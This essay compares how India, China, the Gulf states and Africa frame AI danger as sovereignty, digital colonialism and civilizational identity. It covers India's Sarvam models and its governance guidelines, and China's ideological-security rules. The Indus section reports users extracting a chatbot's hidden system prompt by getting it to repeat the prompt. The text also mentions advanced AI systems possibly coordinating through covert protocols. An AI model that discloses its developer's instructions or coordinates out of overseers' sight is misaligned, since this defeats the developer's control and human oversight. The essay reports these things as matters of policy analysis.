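# How India, China, the Gulf states and Africa frame the dangers of AI: cultural sovereignty, foreign influence and digital colonialism

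## What the terms mean and how the disagreement arose

In Britain, the United States and a few other rich countries, much of the public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns catastrophes in which AI slips out of human control or helps someone kill a great many people. In India, China, the Gulf states and much of Africa, people talk more about dependence. They ask who owns the data, computers and AI models their country relies on, and whose values those models express. Some call the present arrangement a new form of colonial rule.

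People disagree about the worst thing AI could do to a country. In New Delhi, a common fear is that it could leave India dependent on systems that foreigners own and have filled with their own assumptions. Singh and Sengupta (2025), two Accenture researchers in Bengaluru writing in a personal capacity, connect this worry in *Sovereign AI* with an Indian wish to "slow the westernization" of social and moral life. In Beijing, the fear is for the political order. Haime argues in *Civilizational State*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of political language, that Chinese leaders resist Western ideas of democracy and human rights in good part because the ruling party needs another basis for its legitimacy. On this view, a foreign chatbot that explains Chinese history in Western terms looks like a political threat.

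The Saudi state backs HUMAIN, a company that develops Arabic large language models (AI models trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language), so it presumably wants to avoid having to rent AI from others. In Nairobi and other African capitals, the danger of AI is often described as a second colonisation. Chatham House, a London policy institute, has published an essay on how post-colonial societies might escape being "recolonized, this time through foreign technology". In 2023, the British government invited other governments to Bletchley Park, where they agreed a declaration warning of AI's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Atlantic Council, 2025).

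The city names are shorthand. China also signed the Bletchley text. According to *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the signatories acknowledged concerns about loss of control.

Each of these answers is a framing, a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes one problem, one culprit and one remedy over others. Suppose a Kenyan hospital relies on an American AI model. People with different framings will raise different concerns, all of which could be valid. Someone with a sovereigntist framing, in which the main danger of AI is losing national control to foreign states or companies, will notice that the supplier can cancel the contract. Someone with a civilizational framing, in which AI threatens or must serve a long-lived culture with its own values, will ask what the model tells patients about family and death. Someone worried about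 catastrophe will ask whether the same model could help a person design a pathogen.

### Sovereignty and sovereign AI

Sovereignty can be legal, territorial or cultural, and arguments about AI shift between these senses. Legal sovereignty is a state's final authority to make and enforce rules. Singh and Sengupta adopt the German jurist Carl Schmitt's idea that it includes the power to suspend the rules in a crisis. For AI, this raises the question of who may override a system's decision. Territorial sovereignty is control over what lies inside a state's borders, such as data centres and the records they hold. Cultural sovereignty is a people's control over its own language, memory and morals.

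A country can have one of these without the others. Many governments require companies to store data at home, but a foreign firm may still manage it. Senegal's government moved its data onto domestic servers, but a Chinese contractor built the national data centre that opened there in 2021. The Chatham House essay cautions that such moves can look like sovereignty while strengthening foreign interests.

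*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to design, develop and govern AI with its own infrastructure, data and talent. Hardly any country has all of these, so analysts increasingly treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. Governments want it for security, economic growth and culture. Joshi finds the same worry behind all three goals, that a state cannot guard its data, keep the profits or get systems that suit its languages if foreigners own or run the underlying technology.

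Singh and Sengupta turn the idea of degree into a formula. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (D), computing (C), control over models (M) and what they call normative alignment (N), meaning how far its AI carries local languages, values and priorities. The sovereignty index is a weighted sum:

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N, where the weights add up to 1.

Extra spending on data, computing, models or norms brings smaller and smaller gains. Control over models also gets a bonus proportional to data times computing, so a country with plenty of data but no computers gets no bonus. Planners choose how much weight each of the four gets in the index. Suppose a country scores 0.8 on data, 0.3 on computing, 0.2 on models and 0.7 on norms. If data and norms each have a weight of 0.4 and the other two each have 0.1, its index is 0.65. If the weights are swapped, its index falls to 0.35, though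 nothing in the country has changed. Much of the disagreement over whether a state "has" sovereign AI is about those weights.

The term "sovereign AI" owes a lot to the chip company Nvidia. In February 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Dubai that every country needs sovereign AI because "it codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Caulfield, in *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own account of the event, reports that the United Arab Emirates' AI minister replied that his government subscribed completely to this vision. Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, also quotes Huang as saying of this national intelligence, "You cannot allow that to be done by other people." Huang had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the processors. Joshi cites a Washington think tank's finding that Nvidia supplied 52 percent of the AI infrastructure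 projects it tracked worldwide, and ICTworks, a site about technology in poor countries, calls sovereign AI an Nvidia sales channel. By August 2026 Nvidia had reworded its post about the event, which now recommends "AI adapted for each country". Nvidia's interest in the argument doesn't make it wrong, but it helps explain why the term spread so quickly through so many finance ministries.

### Digital colonialism

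The comparison between computing and colonial rule began among academics. Couldry and Mejias (2022), two media scholars who helped to popularise it, trace it in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* to a 2010 conference paper on "postcolonial computing", about how history and power enter the design of computer systems. Casati used the term "digital colonialism" in 2013. Three years later Thatcher and colleagues proposed "data colonialism" and meant it as a metaphor, borrowing from the geographer David Harvey's idea of "accumulation by dispossession", the growth of wealth through taking what others already have.

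Couldry and Mejias use the word "colonialism" literally. Their 2019 book *The Costs of Connection* argued that companies which draw value from the data of daily life are seizing resources in a way comparable to the seizure of land that began historical colonialism. On the account of economic history they follow, slavery and forced labour on colonial plantations supplied industrial capitalism with materials and some of its management methods. If so, the present seizure of data may likewise be laying the ground for an economy that doesn't yet exist. The theory is hard to use on behalf of one hemisphere against another, because the coloniser may be Chinese as easily as American and the colonised may live in Ohio. Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* made the same charge in 2026, quoting both Couldry, who called the taking of data a "deeply colonial act", and members of First Nations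 in Canada.

The version closer to political speech comes from the researcher Michael Kwet. The Institute of Race Relations (2019) introduced his 2019 article on South Africa as an account of how the United States is reinventing colonialism. Kwet's *Digital colonialism* defines the term as the use of digital technology for the "political, economic and social domination" of another nation or territory. He compares undersea cables and cloud server farms to colonial railways and ports. Data leaves as raw material, and foreign firms process it and sell it back as services. Better data improves the services, which attract more users, who supply more data, so the firms' lead keeps growing. His comparison also covers workers, including miners of Congolese cobalt and people in Africa and China who label data for AI. Microsoft, which had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial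 education departments, proposed to collect data on pupils that could follow them into adulthood.

Kwet blames America far more than China. According to figures he cites from the economist Sean Starrs, American firms took 76 percent of the profits in software and IT services and Chinese firms took 10 percent. Those figures date from before ChatGPT and don't cover the market for AI models.

Other scholars have criticised the vocabulary while sympathising with the argument behind it. According to Couldry and Mejias, Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 that people were calling any unequal relation between countries colonial, and that this casts formerly colonised nations as victims who never act for themselves. The objection is serious because governments in Delhi, Abu Dhabi and Dakar do act for themselves when they sign contracts and choose suppliers. Couldry and Mejias also criticise Kwet, arguing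 that his account could be redescribed as surveillance capitalism (profit from watching people's behaviour) in a neo-colonial setting, in which case the word "colonialism" adds little.

The comparison of data to raw materials is also imperfect, because data can be copied. The Congo loses the cobalt it exports, whereas a Nairobi clinic keeps its records when a copy goes to California. Defenders can reply that the profit and the power to decide still leave, which makes this a question about bargaining that researchers can investigate case by case. The digital counterparts to Kwet's gunboats and forts are also weaker than the originals. He points to American surveillance and policing technology, but a health ministry that buys a cloud service usually has some choice, even if the choice is poor.

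### The civilizational state and narrative control

Advocates of the term "civilizational state" use it to mean a state that embodies a whole civilization and so should not have to follow a political model that developed in Europe. The idea's origins are more Western than its use suggests. Haime traces it to the American political scientist Lucian Pye, who wrote in 1990 that China was "a civilization pretending to be a state", and then to the British commentator Martin Jacques, who presented it more favorably in 2009. The Shanghai scholar Zhang Weiwei cited both men in a 2010 conference paper, *The China Model*, and adopted the term as his own in a book the next year. He described China as a fusion of ancient civilization and modern nation-state, with four "supers" (population, territory, history, culture) and four "uniques" (language, politics, society, economics).

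Indian users of the term came to it differently and disagree about whether India is a nation-state. According to The Tribune's *India among few ancient civilisations to emerge as modern nation-state*, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said in January 2026 that India was one of very few ancient civilizations to have become a major modern nation-state. A newspaper column quoted by the South China Morning Post had denied that India was a nation-state at all. NatStrat, an Indian think tank, takes a middle position, in which India keeps the existing system of sovereign states and adds "civilisational confidence" to it. The historian Haiyun Ma saw the language spreading into protocol at the 2023 G20 meeting, when a dinner invitation called the head of state "President of Bharat", after a king in Hindu mythology.

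Critics doubt the history. Haime points out that foreign dynasties twice conquered China, and that Korea, Japan and Taiwan share much of China's heritage but chose liberal democracy. Mawdsley (2023), in *Introduction India as a 'civilizational state'*, places the Chinese and Indian versions among several "authoritarian-populist" ones. Sela, in *Imagined Civilization*, notes that advocates present "civilization" as the native idea and "nation" as the foreign one, although the word "civilization" reached Asia from the West in the nineteenth century.

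The link to AI is narrative control, or power over which accounts of a country's history, politics and identity people encounter. Singh and Sengupta draw on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who argued that rulers hold power through the stories a society accepts as well as through resources. On that view, a model that Indian engineers trained in India on foreign texts might still not be sovereign. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin scholar in Canada, made the same point to Axios, saying that chatbots' answers shape how people understand their own culture and what they take to be true. But "narrative control" covers both a minority that wants its own history told and a government that wants only the official history told. A state that claims to speak for an entire civilization can easily present its demand for only the official history as a wish to have its own history told.

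### Catastrophic risk and the four summits

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large, possibly irreversible harm from AI. It includes misuse that kills large numbers of people, and loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China.

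Governments took up the subject at a series of summits whose names shifted from "safety" to "action" and then "impact". According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, the AI Seoul Summit on 21–22 May 2024 and the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the series hosted by a global majority country. It had 600,000 recorded participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, according to Brookings (2026). CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, notes that the New Delhi closing declaration contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". The next summit meets in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates should host the following one in 2028.

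France dropped "safety" from the summit's title a year before India hosted, and by CEPA's account American officials came to Paris to argue for building fast and avoiding constraints. Given that order of events, the change from "safety" to "impact" doesn't look like the Global South (a loose name for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East outside the rich industrial group) taking over the agenda.

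### Sovereigntist talk in Europe, Russia and the United States

Some in the West also fear foreign AI. Singh and Sengupta report that the European Commission wants public and private investment to reduce Europe's dependence on outside providers of AI and cloud computing, and they cite the French company Mistral and the cloud project Gaia-X as examples of the same aim. Seen from Africa, Europe can also be a source of foreign influence. The Chatham House essay describes the EU's AI rules as both a protection for European autonomy and an unwelcome export of European individualism.

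A South China Morning Post columnist writes that Vladimir Putin's government increasingly presents Russia as the heir of an Orthodox Christian civilization. The Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia* describes Moscow, Beijing and Washington as all promoting stories of a "civilisational race" in AI.

The American form of this fear is louder than most. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes a school of thought in which Beijing's moral vision will take root worldwide if China masters the technology first. The same claim about Washington would be accepted in much of the Chinese debate. The positions differ in that Andreessen fears losing a lead in AI, which a country like Kenya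 has never had.

### Who speaks for a region

Officials, company founders, scholars and ordinary citizens talk about AI differently within each of India, China, the Gulf and Africa. China is the clearest example. The Communist Party generally does not use the phrase "civilizational state", as Haime observes, but scholars close to the leadership promote it. One of them, Zhang, led a study session in 2021 for the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, and has called for a distinct Chinese "discourse and narrative system". It would be a mistake to treat his views as Beijing's official position or to ignore them.

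Public discourse covers what people say where fellow citizens or other governments can hear it, including laws and official documents, speeches, company announcements, scholarship, journalism, campaigns and opinion polls. These sources are reliable about different things. A regulation binds people, so it is good evidence of what a government will enforce, though it may be weaker evidence of what officials privately fear. A minister at a summit speaks partly to investors. Founders who warn against foreign models often have a domestic one to sell, as Huang had chips to sell. Scholars can be franker, but some of the best-known critics of digital colonialism have worked at American universities, far from the clinics and schools they describe. Polls matter because most people never publish an opinion about AI, and their worries may differ from those of people who do.

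## India: dependence on foreign AI as a second colonisation

Indian writers were comparing AI to colonial rule before ChatGPT was released. One of the fullest statements came from Rajiv Malhotra, an Indian-American author with a computer science degree who has spent some three decades attacking "Western Universalism", his term for treating Western history as everyone's reference point. In *Digital Colonization*, an extract from his book *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, Malhotra (2021) warned that India might already be well on the way to becoming a digital colony and that its intellectuals were not taking this seriously. He added that some well-meaning people had advised him to avoid the subject because it might upset "the fragile psychological equilibrium of many Indians".

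### Malhotra's argument, step by step

Malhotra starts with claims about data and ends with a claim about history. The steps need different kinds of evidence.

1. India has data of unusual value, because its people, cultures and natural resources are so varied, but the data sit unsorted in separate ministries. Foreign organisations that understand their worth better than Indian officials do sometimes siphon them off. An audit of the ministries' contracts could test this.
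2. Machine-learning systems turn the data into psychological profiles of different groups of Indians, covering their habits, weaknesses, relationships and ideological leanings. Companies do profile their users for advertising, so this much is beyond dispute. Malhotra also writes that Facebook, Twitter and Google know more about Indians than the people themselves do, which is rhetoric.
3. The profiles give the companies power over the public. They choose which people and messages go viral, so they can make or ruin a reputation, and they weaken older sources of authority. Companies plainly control what spreads. How much this changes what people believe is much harder to establish, and Malhotra needs the effect to be large.
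4. The companies use this power to promote their own values. A platform that champions particular values can't be neutral, which is close to true by definition. But Malhotra adds that those values are "invariably based on its civilizational ethos", and that is a shaky generalisation. Americans disagree bitterly about the values he has in mind, and Twitter changed many of its rules on speech when it changed owners.
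5. The British did all this before. Indology, the study of Indian languages, texts and society, gave colonial rulers a model of how each group would behave and let them set a policy for each. After the Second World War American universities took over the job under the name of South Asian studies. This is an interpretation of history. It fits colonial censuses and caste surveys better than it fits the scholarship as a whole, since many leading Indologists were German and Germany ruled no part of India.

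Someone who accepts the claims about data and profiling could still object to the word "colonisation", because Indians can choose to leave Facebook but could not choose to leave British rule. Malhotra replies that Indians are addicted to foreign platforms and rely on them for critical services, and that the leaders who could organise an exit behave like the eighteenth-century elites who helped the British map the country's weak points. The strength of the colonial comparison therefore depends largely on how hard it would be to switch.

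Malhotra was writing mainly about social networks, which rank what Indians write to each other. A chatbot writes the answer itself, so the claim about foreign values matters more than it did in 2021. The claim about profiling now depends on what data the chatbot's owner keeps and how the owner uses it.

In a friendly review for Business Standard, *The threats of 'Western Universalism'*, Ajit Balakrishnan called Malhotra's view "worth a careful read" and mostly summarised the book. Malhotra's list of threats includes lost jobs, Chinese military AI and a West that uses technology to upgrade its own people until Indians are to them roughly what animals are to humans now. He lists Alibaba and Huawei among the colonisers alongside Google and Amazon. He says Indians who hand over their data in return for amusement will become a nation of "Happy Morons".

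Balakrishnan reported two of Malhotra's claims without enough scrutiny. Malhotra notes that the Chinese and Indian economies were about the same size in the 1980s, at $191 billion and $186 billion, and that China's had since grown to five times India's. He attributes this to China's freedom from prolonged foreign rule. But India had been independent for more than thirty years when the two were level, so colonial rule is an odd explanation for a gap that opened afterwards. Malhotra also objects to Western intellectuals who equate the struggle of Dalits, the communities at the bottom of the caste order, with that of African Americans. He is right that caste and race differ, but a civilizational framing can easily make a dispute among Indians look like foreign interference. Dalit leaders such as B. R. Ambedkar were attacking caste in the 1930s, long before American platforms existed.

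### Cotton and cloth

By 2026 the comparison to colonisation also had an economic version. Vivek Raghavan, who earlier worked on India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, is a co-founder of Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that builds AI models for Indian languages. In November 2026 he told the Bengaluru Tech Summit, "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He compared this to India a hundred years ago, when it was a colony that exported cotton and imported cloth.

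Comparing dependence on foreign AI to colonisation carries particular weight in India. Under British rule, Indian cotton went to the mills of Lancashire and came back as cheap cloth, which took much of the market from Indian weavers. Gandhi turned the boycott of foreign cloth into a mass campaign, with the spinning wheel as its emblem.

Raghavan describes the same loop as Kwet, with chatbots in place of cloud services. The questions Indians type go abroad and help to train the model. Raghavan thinks Indians should worry that their country is the largest user of ChatGPT, though many are proud of it.

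The loop is real but probably weaker than he suggests. Conversations help a company find where its model fails, but a large language model learns most of what it knows from other text. If every Indian stopped using ChatGPT tomorrow, OpenAI would lose revenue and some useful feedback, but its model would be about as capable as before.

The colonial comparison works better for the cloth that India imported. Imperial trade hurt weavers most directly, and the staff of India's huge outsourcing industry may be their modern equivalent. Palit and Kaur (2026), in *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*, a study for a research institute in Singapore, warn that models like China's DeepSeek could begin to displace low-cost service work and erode India's long-held advantage in information technology. The comparison is weaker on trade policy, which was made largely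 in London under colonial rule, whereas today's Indian government can subsidise, tax or ban products as it chooses and has already banned TikTok.

Raghavan has a commercial interest in this argument. On the day of the cotton speech, Sarvam announced "Token Factory", a service that gives developers access to its own models and to "global" ones through a single interface. Sarvam presents it as an Indian alternative for running models on processors located in India. Raghavan's complaint therefore concerns where a model runs and who controls the service, not every use of a foreign model. Sarvam is also partly funded from abroad. Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026) lists the Californian firm Khosla Ventures among the backers who have given it $54 million.

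His case also rests on keeping the skill to build technology, which would matter even if Indian queries never trained a foreign model. In a speech at the New Delhi summit in February, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he called the race for the largest model or fastest chip a matter of "transitory technical advantages". He argued that, over a long enough period, sovereignty beats any short-term technical lead. As proof that a country can succeed despite a late start, he cited Aadhaar, for which Indian engineers replaced proprietary technology with their own open-source system.

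### Who holds the kill switch

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said at the summit that many people had at first advised India to use open-source models from abroad and concentrate on applications. NDTV's *No More Borrowed AI, India Needs Independent Models With "Kill Switch"* quotes him calling this "fairly sound advice". After long discussions with experts, officials decided that India needed some capacity of its own, though its models "need not necessarily be very large".

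Krishnan gave two reasons. Foreign models don't reflect India's languages and culture well enough, and as AI matures India could find that "somebody else holds the kill switch". The two problems need different remedies. If India runs a downloaded foreign model on its own machines, nobody abroad can turn it off, but it still has whatever assumptions its makers gave it. If Indians train their own model but run it on an American cloud, they can choose what it learns, but it could be shut off from abroad.

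Indians can point to cases of services being cut off. ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026) reports that in 2025 a large American software provider abruptly suspended services to a big Indian company to comply with foreign sanctions, freezing the company's daily work until a court intervened. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to shut foreign nationals out of its most advanced models, Raghavan's co-founder Pratyush Kumar called it "a strong reminder of why sovereignty matters", according to Teluguz's *Sarvam CEO Pushes for Sovereign AI*.

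The government's main response is the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of 10,370 crore rupees (a little over a billion dollars) that buys access to processors, gathers datasets and supports companies that build models. By the end of August 2025 it was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 graphics processors at subsidised rates. Under the scheme, Sarvam trained its models on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips with a core group of about 15 people, which Raghavan says would have been impossible without the grant. The larger model has 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Raghavan claims it outperforms DeepSeek's R1, a much bigger Chinese model from a year earlier, but concedes that the state of the art has since advanced.

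### Can India afford it?

Some leading figures in Indian technology thought the plan was a poor use of money. Palit and Kaur cite Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of the software company Infosys and an architect of Aadhaar, who wanted India to put infrastructure ahead of foundation models, and the chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services, who saw no huge advantage in a country building its own. Good models are available from abroad, many of them free, and the money spent training another could instead pay for a clinic or a crop-advice service that runs on an existing model.

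Palit and Kaur note that India has struggled to build its own technology before. A state-owned chip maker set up in 1976 didn't produce the results its founders hoped for. After TikTok left the Indian market, local imitators such as Chingari and Mitron couldn't match its recommendation system, even though they no longer had to compete with it. India spends 0.6 percent of its national income on research and development, compared with China's 2.4 percent. Palit and Kaur still favour building some domestic capacity in stages, with private money and open-source tools, because foreign governments and companies could otherwise control access, features and prices during a political stand-off.

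Kiran Gajendra, the network engineer who wrote the ThePrint column, accepts that the Sarvam model is sovereign but points out that it depends on foreign technology. India can't make the Nvidia chips. Three companies make the memory, none of them Indian. The design software comes from the United States, and a Dutch company supplies the machines that etch the chips. Raghavan agrees about the hardware. "We will have to import", he told Business Today, though he thought this might change in perhaps five years.

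Gajendra worries more about what protection would do to Indian companies. For decades after independence, India sheltered its manufacturers from foreign competition, and their cars and phones stayed dated and scarce. If the government now promises to buy Indian AI, it may get companies that survive only because the state has to buy from them, which he describes as "dependence wearing a national flag". He wants a fixed end date for the support. In June 2026, another columnist in ThePrint raised the opposite concern, that India was funding models without getting its companies to use them, while Beijing had set a target of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027.

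The cost objection is strong against trying to match American or Chinese frontier models, which Krishnan isn't proposing. It is weaker against building modest models for jobs that foreign companies have little reason to do well. Maya Sherman, an AI policy researcher and former Israeli innovation attaché in India, said in Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026) that she had not yet seen a country that could do everything itself. If so, Indians have to decide which dependencies to accept, and "sovereign or colony" misdescribes that choice.

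### The values in post-training

BharatGen, a government-funded project led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, received 989 crore rupees (more than $100 million) from the Mission. It has released a model with 17 billion parameters that works in 22 Indian languages. Its founding director, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, accepts that some dependence is unavoidable. But he said in Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) that India must keep control of its data, of how its models are designed and trained, and of "the values embedded in post-training".

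A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, or have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and adjust it towards the preferred ones. Whoever writes the instructions for those comparisons decides what counts as a good answer, and might favour advice that centres on what an individual wants or advice that gives more weight to duties to parents. Shaastra's article argues more broadly that models trained mostly on Western internet text carry assumptions about rationality, individual agency and social relationships. Open Magazine's *Cultural Innovation* calls the result a "flattening of worldviews".

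The best evidence in the Shaastra article is more modest than this. Members of the Ho, an indigenous people in the eastern state of Jharkhand, cook the yellow flowers of the amaltas tree, which they call *hari ba*. When asked for the recipe, a chatbot treated the name as a misspelling and explained how to stir-fry vegetables. A model that recommends Tylenol and cites the Mayo Clinic isn't much use to an Indian farmer. These failures come from gaps in knowledge, and better data would fix many of them. They don't show that the model holds Western values, which would need separate tests.

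The Ho also complicate the idea of an Indian "we". Chameli, a Ho community worker, told Shaastra that Hindi and Santhali, both Indian languages, threatened to erase hers because young people find it easier to communicate in them online. Manu Chopra, whose company Karya pays people in such communities to record their speech, defines sovereignty by how much say each user has over the technology. He warns against an "extractive system" in which communities supply the data and someone else makes all the money. An Indian company could run such a system as easily as an American one, and Karya itself has to avoid doing so.

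### The Indus prompt

The question of whose values AI reflects became concrete when Sarvam launched Indus, a chatbot built on its 105-billion-parameter model. Sarvam released a trial version to the public on 20 February 2026, according to Business Today's *Indus by Sarvam* (2026). Like other chatbots, Indus follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users don't normally see.

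After the launch, a text that users had apparently extracted from the app circulated online as its system prompt. It reportedly tells the model to be proud of India as a civilizational state, to treat Indian courts and laws as authoritative, and to avoid undermining rulings with words like "though critics disagree". The model is also told to present foreign sanctions and travel bans as political decisions, and not to adopt terms such as "pogrom", "ethnic cleansing" or "genocide" as its own when they come from foreign media or campaign groups.

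The evidence for this is the app's own output, which is suggestive but not proof. Users often extract prompts by getting a model to repeat them, but a model may skip lines, paraphrase or make things up. The circulated text is also incomplete, breaking off partway through a list of "critical rules". Sarvam could confirm the wording by publishing the prompt, as some developers do. Several people independently extracting the same text would be almost as conclusive. Even an accurate copy would only describe the app on one day, since a developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes, and it would not show who chose the words. Sarvam had a government grant and hoped for the government's business, which would give it a reason to please ministers even if none had asked.

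If the text is genuine, the rule about "pogrom" matters most. In 2002 more than a thousand people, most of them Muslims, died in riots in Gujarat while Narendra Modi, now prime minister, ran the state. Investigators appointed by the Supreme Court found no case against him. Many scholars, some of them Indian, call the killings a pogrom. An instruction that treats the word as a foreign label makes a dispute among Indians look like one with outsiders, much as Malhotra does with caste.

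Defenders of the prompt reply that every chatbot reflects its makers' views, and that an American company's model is hardly neutral on Indian court rulings. One argument online was that even dodgy national models would be better than a world in which half a dozen corporations cornered the market. Critics answered that a state-backed model is different because all taxpayers pay for it, the government has an interest in how it is described, and the model might become the official source of truth. The critics seem right to me about any model that officials use in their work. According to Sarvam AI, Maharashtra has approved Indus for about 2,500 state officials, who will use it to research policy and draft replies. Their version may run on a different prompt.

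Ministers had already shown concern about how chatbots describe the government. Nover reports in *A warning from India* that in early 2024 Google's Gemini told a user that some experts considered Modi's policies fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, declared the answer a direct violation of Indian rules on online content. There is also evidence to support the fear of foreign steering. Pradeep describes in *Grok's 'white genocide' modification is a wake-up call for India's regulators* how an unauthorised change made Elon Musk's chatbot start talking about a nonexistent genocide in South Africa. People who can edit a chatbot's instructions can change what it tells users in other countries.

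Xavier, in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, gives a reason to worry about the Indian editors in particular. He considers India's technology policy democratic on the whole, and credits the Supreme Court with making privacy a constitutional right in 2017. But India regularly ranks among the countries with the most government internet shutdowns, and some of its rules for large platforms favour the state's access to data over citizens' privacy.

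### Loss of control in India's guidelines

Malhotra does fear for India's existence, but the threat he sees is China's military AI. The best source on the fear that people might lose control of AI itself is the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which a committee appointed by the IT ministry wrote and the government released in November 2025. The foreword criticises the fact that a few global players hold most of the world's computing, data and models. The committee lists six categories of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. Market concentration comes under systemic risks, so the list includes both dependence and loss of control.

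The committee devotes a section to loss of control. Because AI systems can develop in ways that are hard to predict, it says a person should be able to review or override them at critical points. Where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, it recommends circuit breakers and other automatic limits. It also mentions that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols, a familiar worry in the British and American debate.

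The committee describes loss of control on a smaller scale, though, as something that "could disrupt public order and safety", and its examples are closer to a market crash or a power cut than to a permanent loss of human authority. It does not name biological weapons in any of its six categories. One of its seven guiding principles is "Innovation over Restraint". It sees no need for a separate AI law at present and relies heavily on voluntary commitments.

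The committee wants India's risk framework to rest on empirical evidence of harm, which a national database of AI incidents would help to supply. This approach is sensible for deepfakes and biased hiring software, where harm is frequent and regulators can learn from each case. It is less suited to catastrophes that haven't happened, because the database would have no record of them. The committee also recommends scenario planning and simulation exercises, which could fill part of the gap if officials act on them.

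Later accounts of the guidelines tend to leave out loss of control. In its December summary, the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's publicity office, gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of the risks. It also stated that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", which overstates their force, since most of their recommendations are not binding. A commentary in The Wire similarly objects, from a civil-liberties perspective, that the guidelines encourage people to see unfair or opaque systems as lapses in "responsible innovation" rather than as legal wrongs.

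Krishnan's "kill switch" refers to his fear that a foreigner will be able to switch off India's AI, whereas people who worry about loss of control fear that nobody will be able to switch off a dangerous system. A country that runs its own models would have the switch in both cases, provided that it could tell when to use it. That judgement may soon matter for Sarvam, which plans a trillion-parameter model for work that small models can't do. Business Standard lists cybersecurity and biomolecules among the model's uses, and in both fields the same skill can protect people or kill them. The committee gives India's AI Safety Institute the job of testing and research, but for now leaves much of the decision about safeguards to the companies.

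## China: political security at home, opposition to digital colonialism abroad

India's government mostly recommends safeguards and lets companies decide which to adopt, whereas Chinese regulators give companies a list of dangers, tell them how many test questions to prepare, and require them to register a model before launch. Threats to the political order come first on the list. Chinese scholars accuse Western companies of colonising poorer countries through AI, and some of China's best-known computer scientists warn that people could lose control of it. All of them use the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security", so an official who promises "AI *anquan*" may mean stopping a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen, protecting a power grid from hackers, or making sure people can switch an AI system off.

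### Why a chatbot's answers count as national security

The reasoning behind the list is older than ChatGPT. *Ideological Security as National Security*, a 2019 essay translated by the think tank CSIS, starts from a 2014 speech in which Xi Jinping made political security the "fundamental principle" of national security. Tang Aijun, who wrote it, teaches at the Central Party School, where the Communist Party trains its officials. He says a state has ideological security when its dominant ideology is relatively free from threats at home and abroad, and the state can keep it that way. Tang argues that rulers need people to believe that the country's institutions are the right ones, that ideology supplies this belief, and that Western talk of freedom, democracy and human rights weakens it. He therefore sees such talk as a danger to the political system as well as to Chinese culture.

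Many governments would agree that a state needs legitimacy, but Tang goes much further by treating rival ideas as threats, including unofficial values and currents of thought inside China. One of his tests of ideological security is whether the rulers can fully direct the institutions that spread ideas. By that test, a government becomes more secure as it controls more of the press, whether or not readers believe what they read. Another test is whether most people identify with the official ideology, which censorship alone can't guarantee.

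In *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对* (2025), Yang Xiaotong, a researcher at Zhejiang University, treats generative AI as an ideological risk. Yang cites figures from Alibaba's research institute that English makes up 59.8 percent of online text and Chinese 1.3 percent, and argues that models therefore absorb Western assumptions and marginalize Marxism, which is scarce in their training data. In Yang's account, a chatbot that sounds like a sympathetic person then passes those assumptions on as friendly advice. Yang also fears that deepfakes showing an invented, benevolent colonial past will weaken the memory of liberation movements in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

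The language figures describe the training data, not the values of a finished model, which developers can change in post-training. Yang in effect accepts this by proposing to build guidance on core socialist values into the chat interface and to use official ideology as the main check when selecting data. Yang also concedes that Chinese models such as DeepSeek carry ideological risks, since they rely on the same language technology as ChatGPT. This helps explain why Beijing's rules bear so heavily on Chinese companies. The leading American chatbots aren't officially available in mainland China, but keeping foreign models out would not remove the risks Yang sees in domestic ones.

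### The 31 risks

The main regulation, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, requires companies to uphold core socialist values and to prevent content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity. Broader security laws from 2015 and 2017 reinforce these duties, according to *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. The twelve official core socialist values include democracy, freedom and the rule of law, and what counts as a breach depends on how the Communist Party interprets those words.

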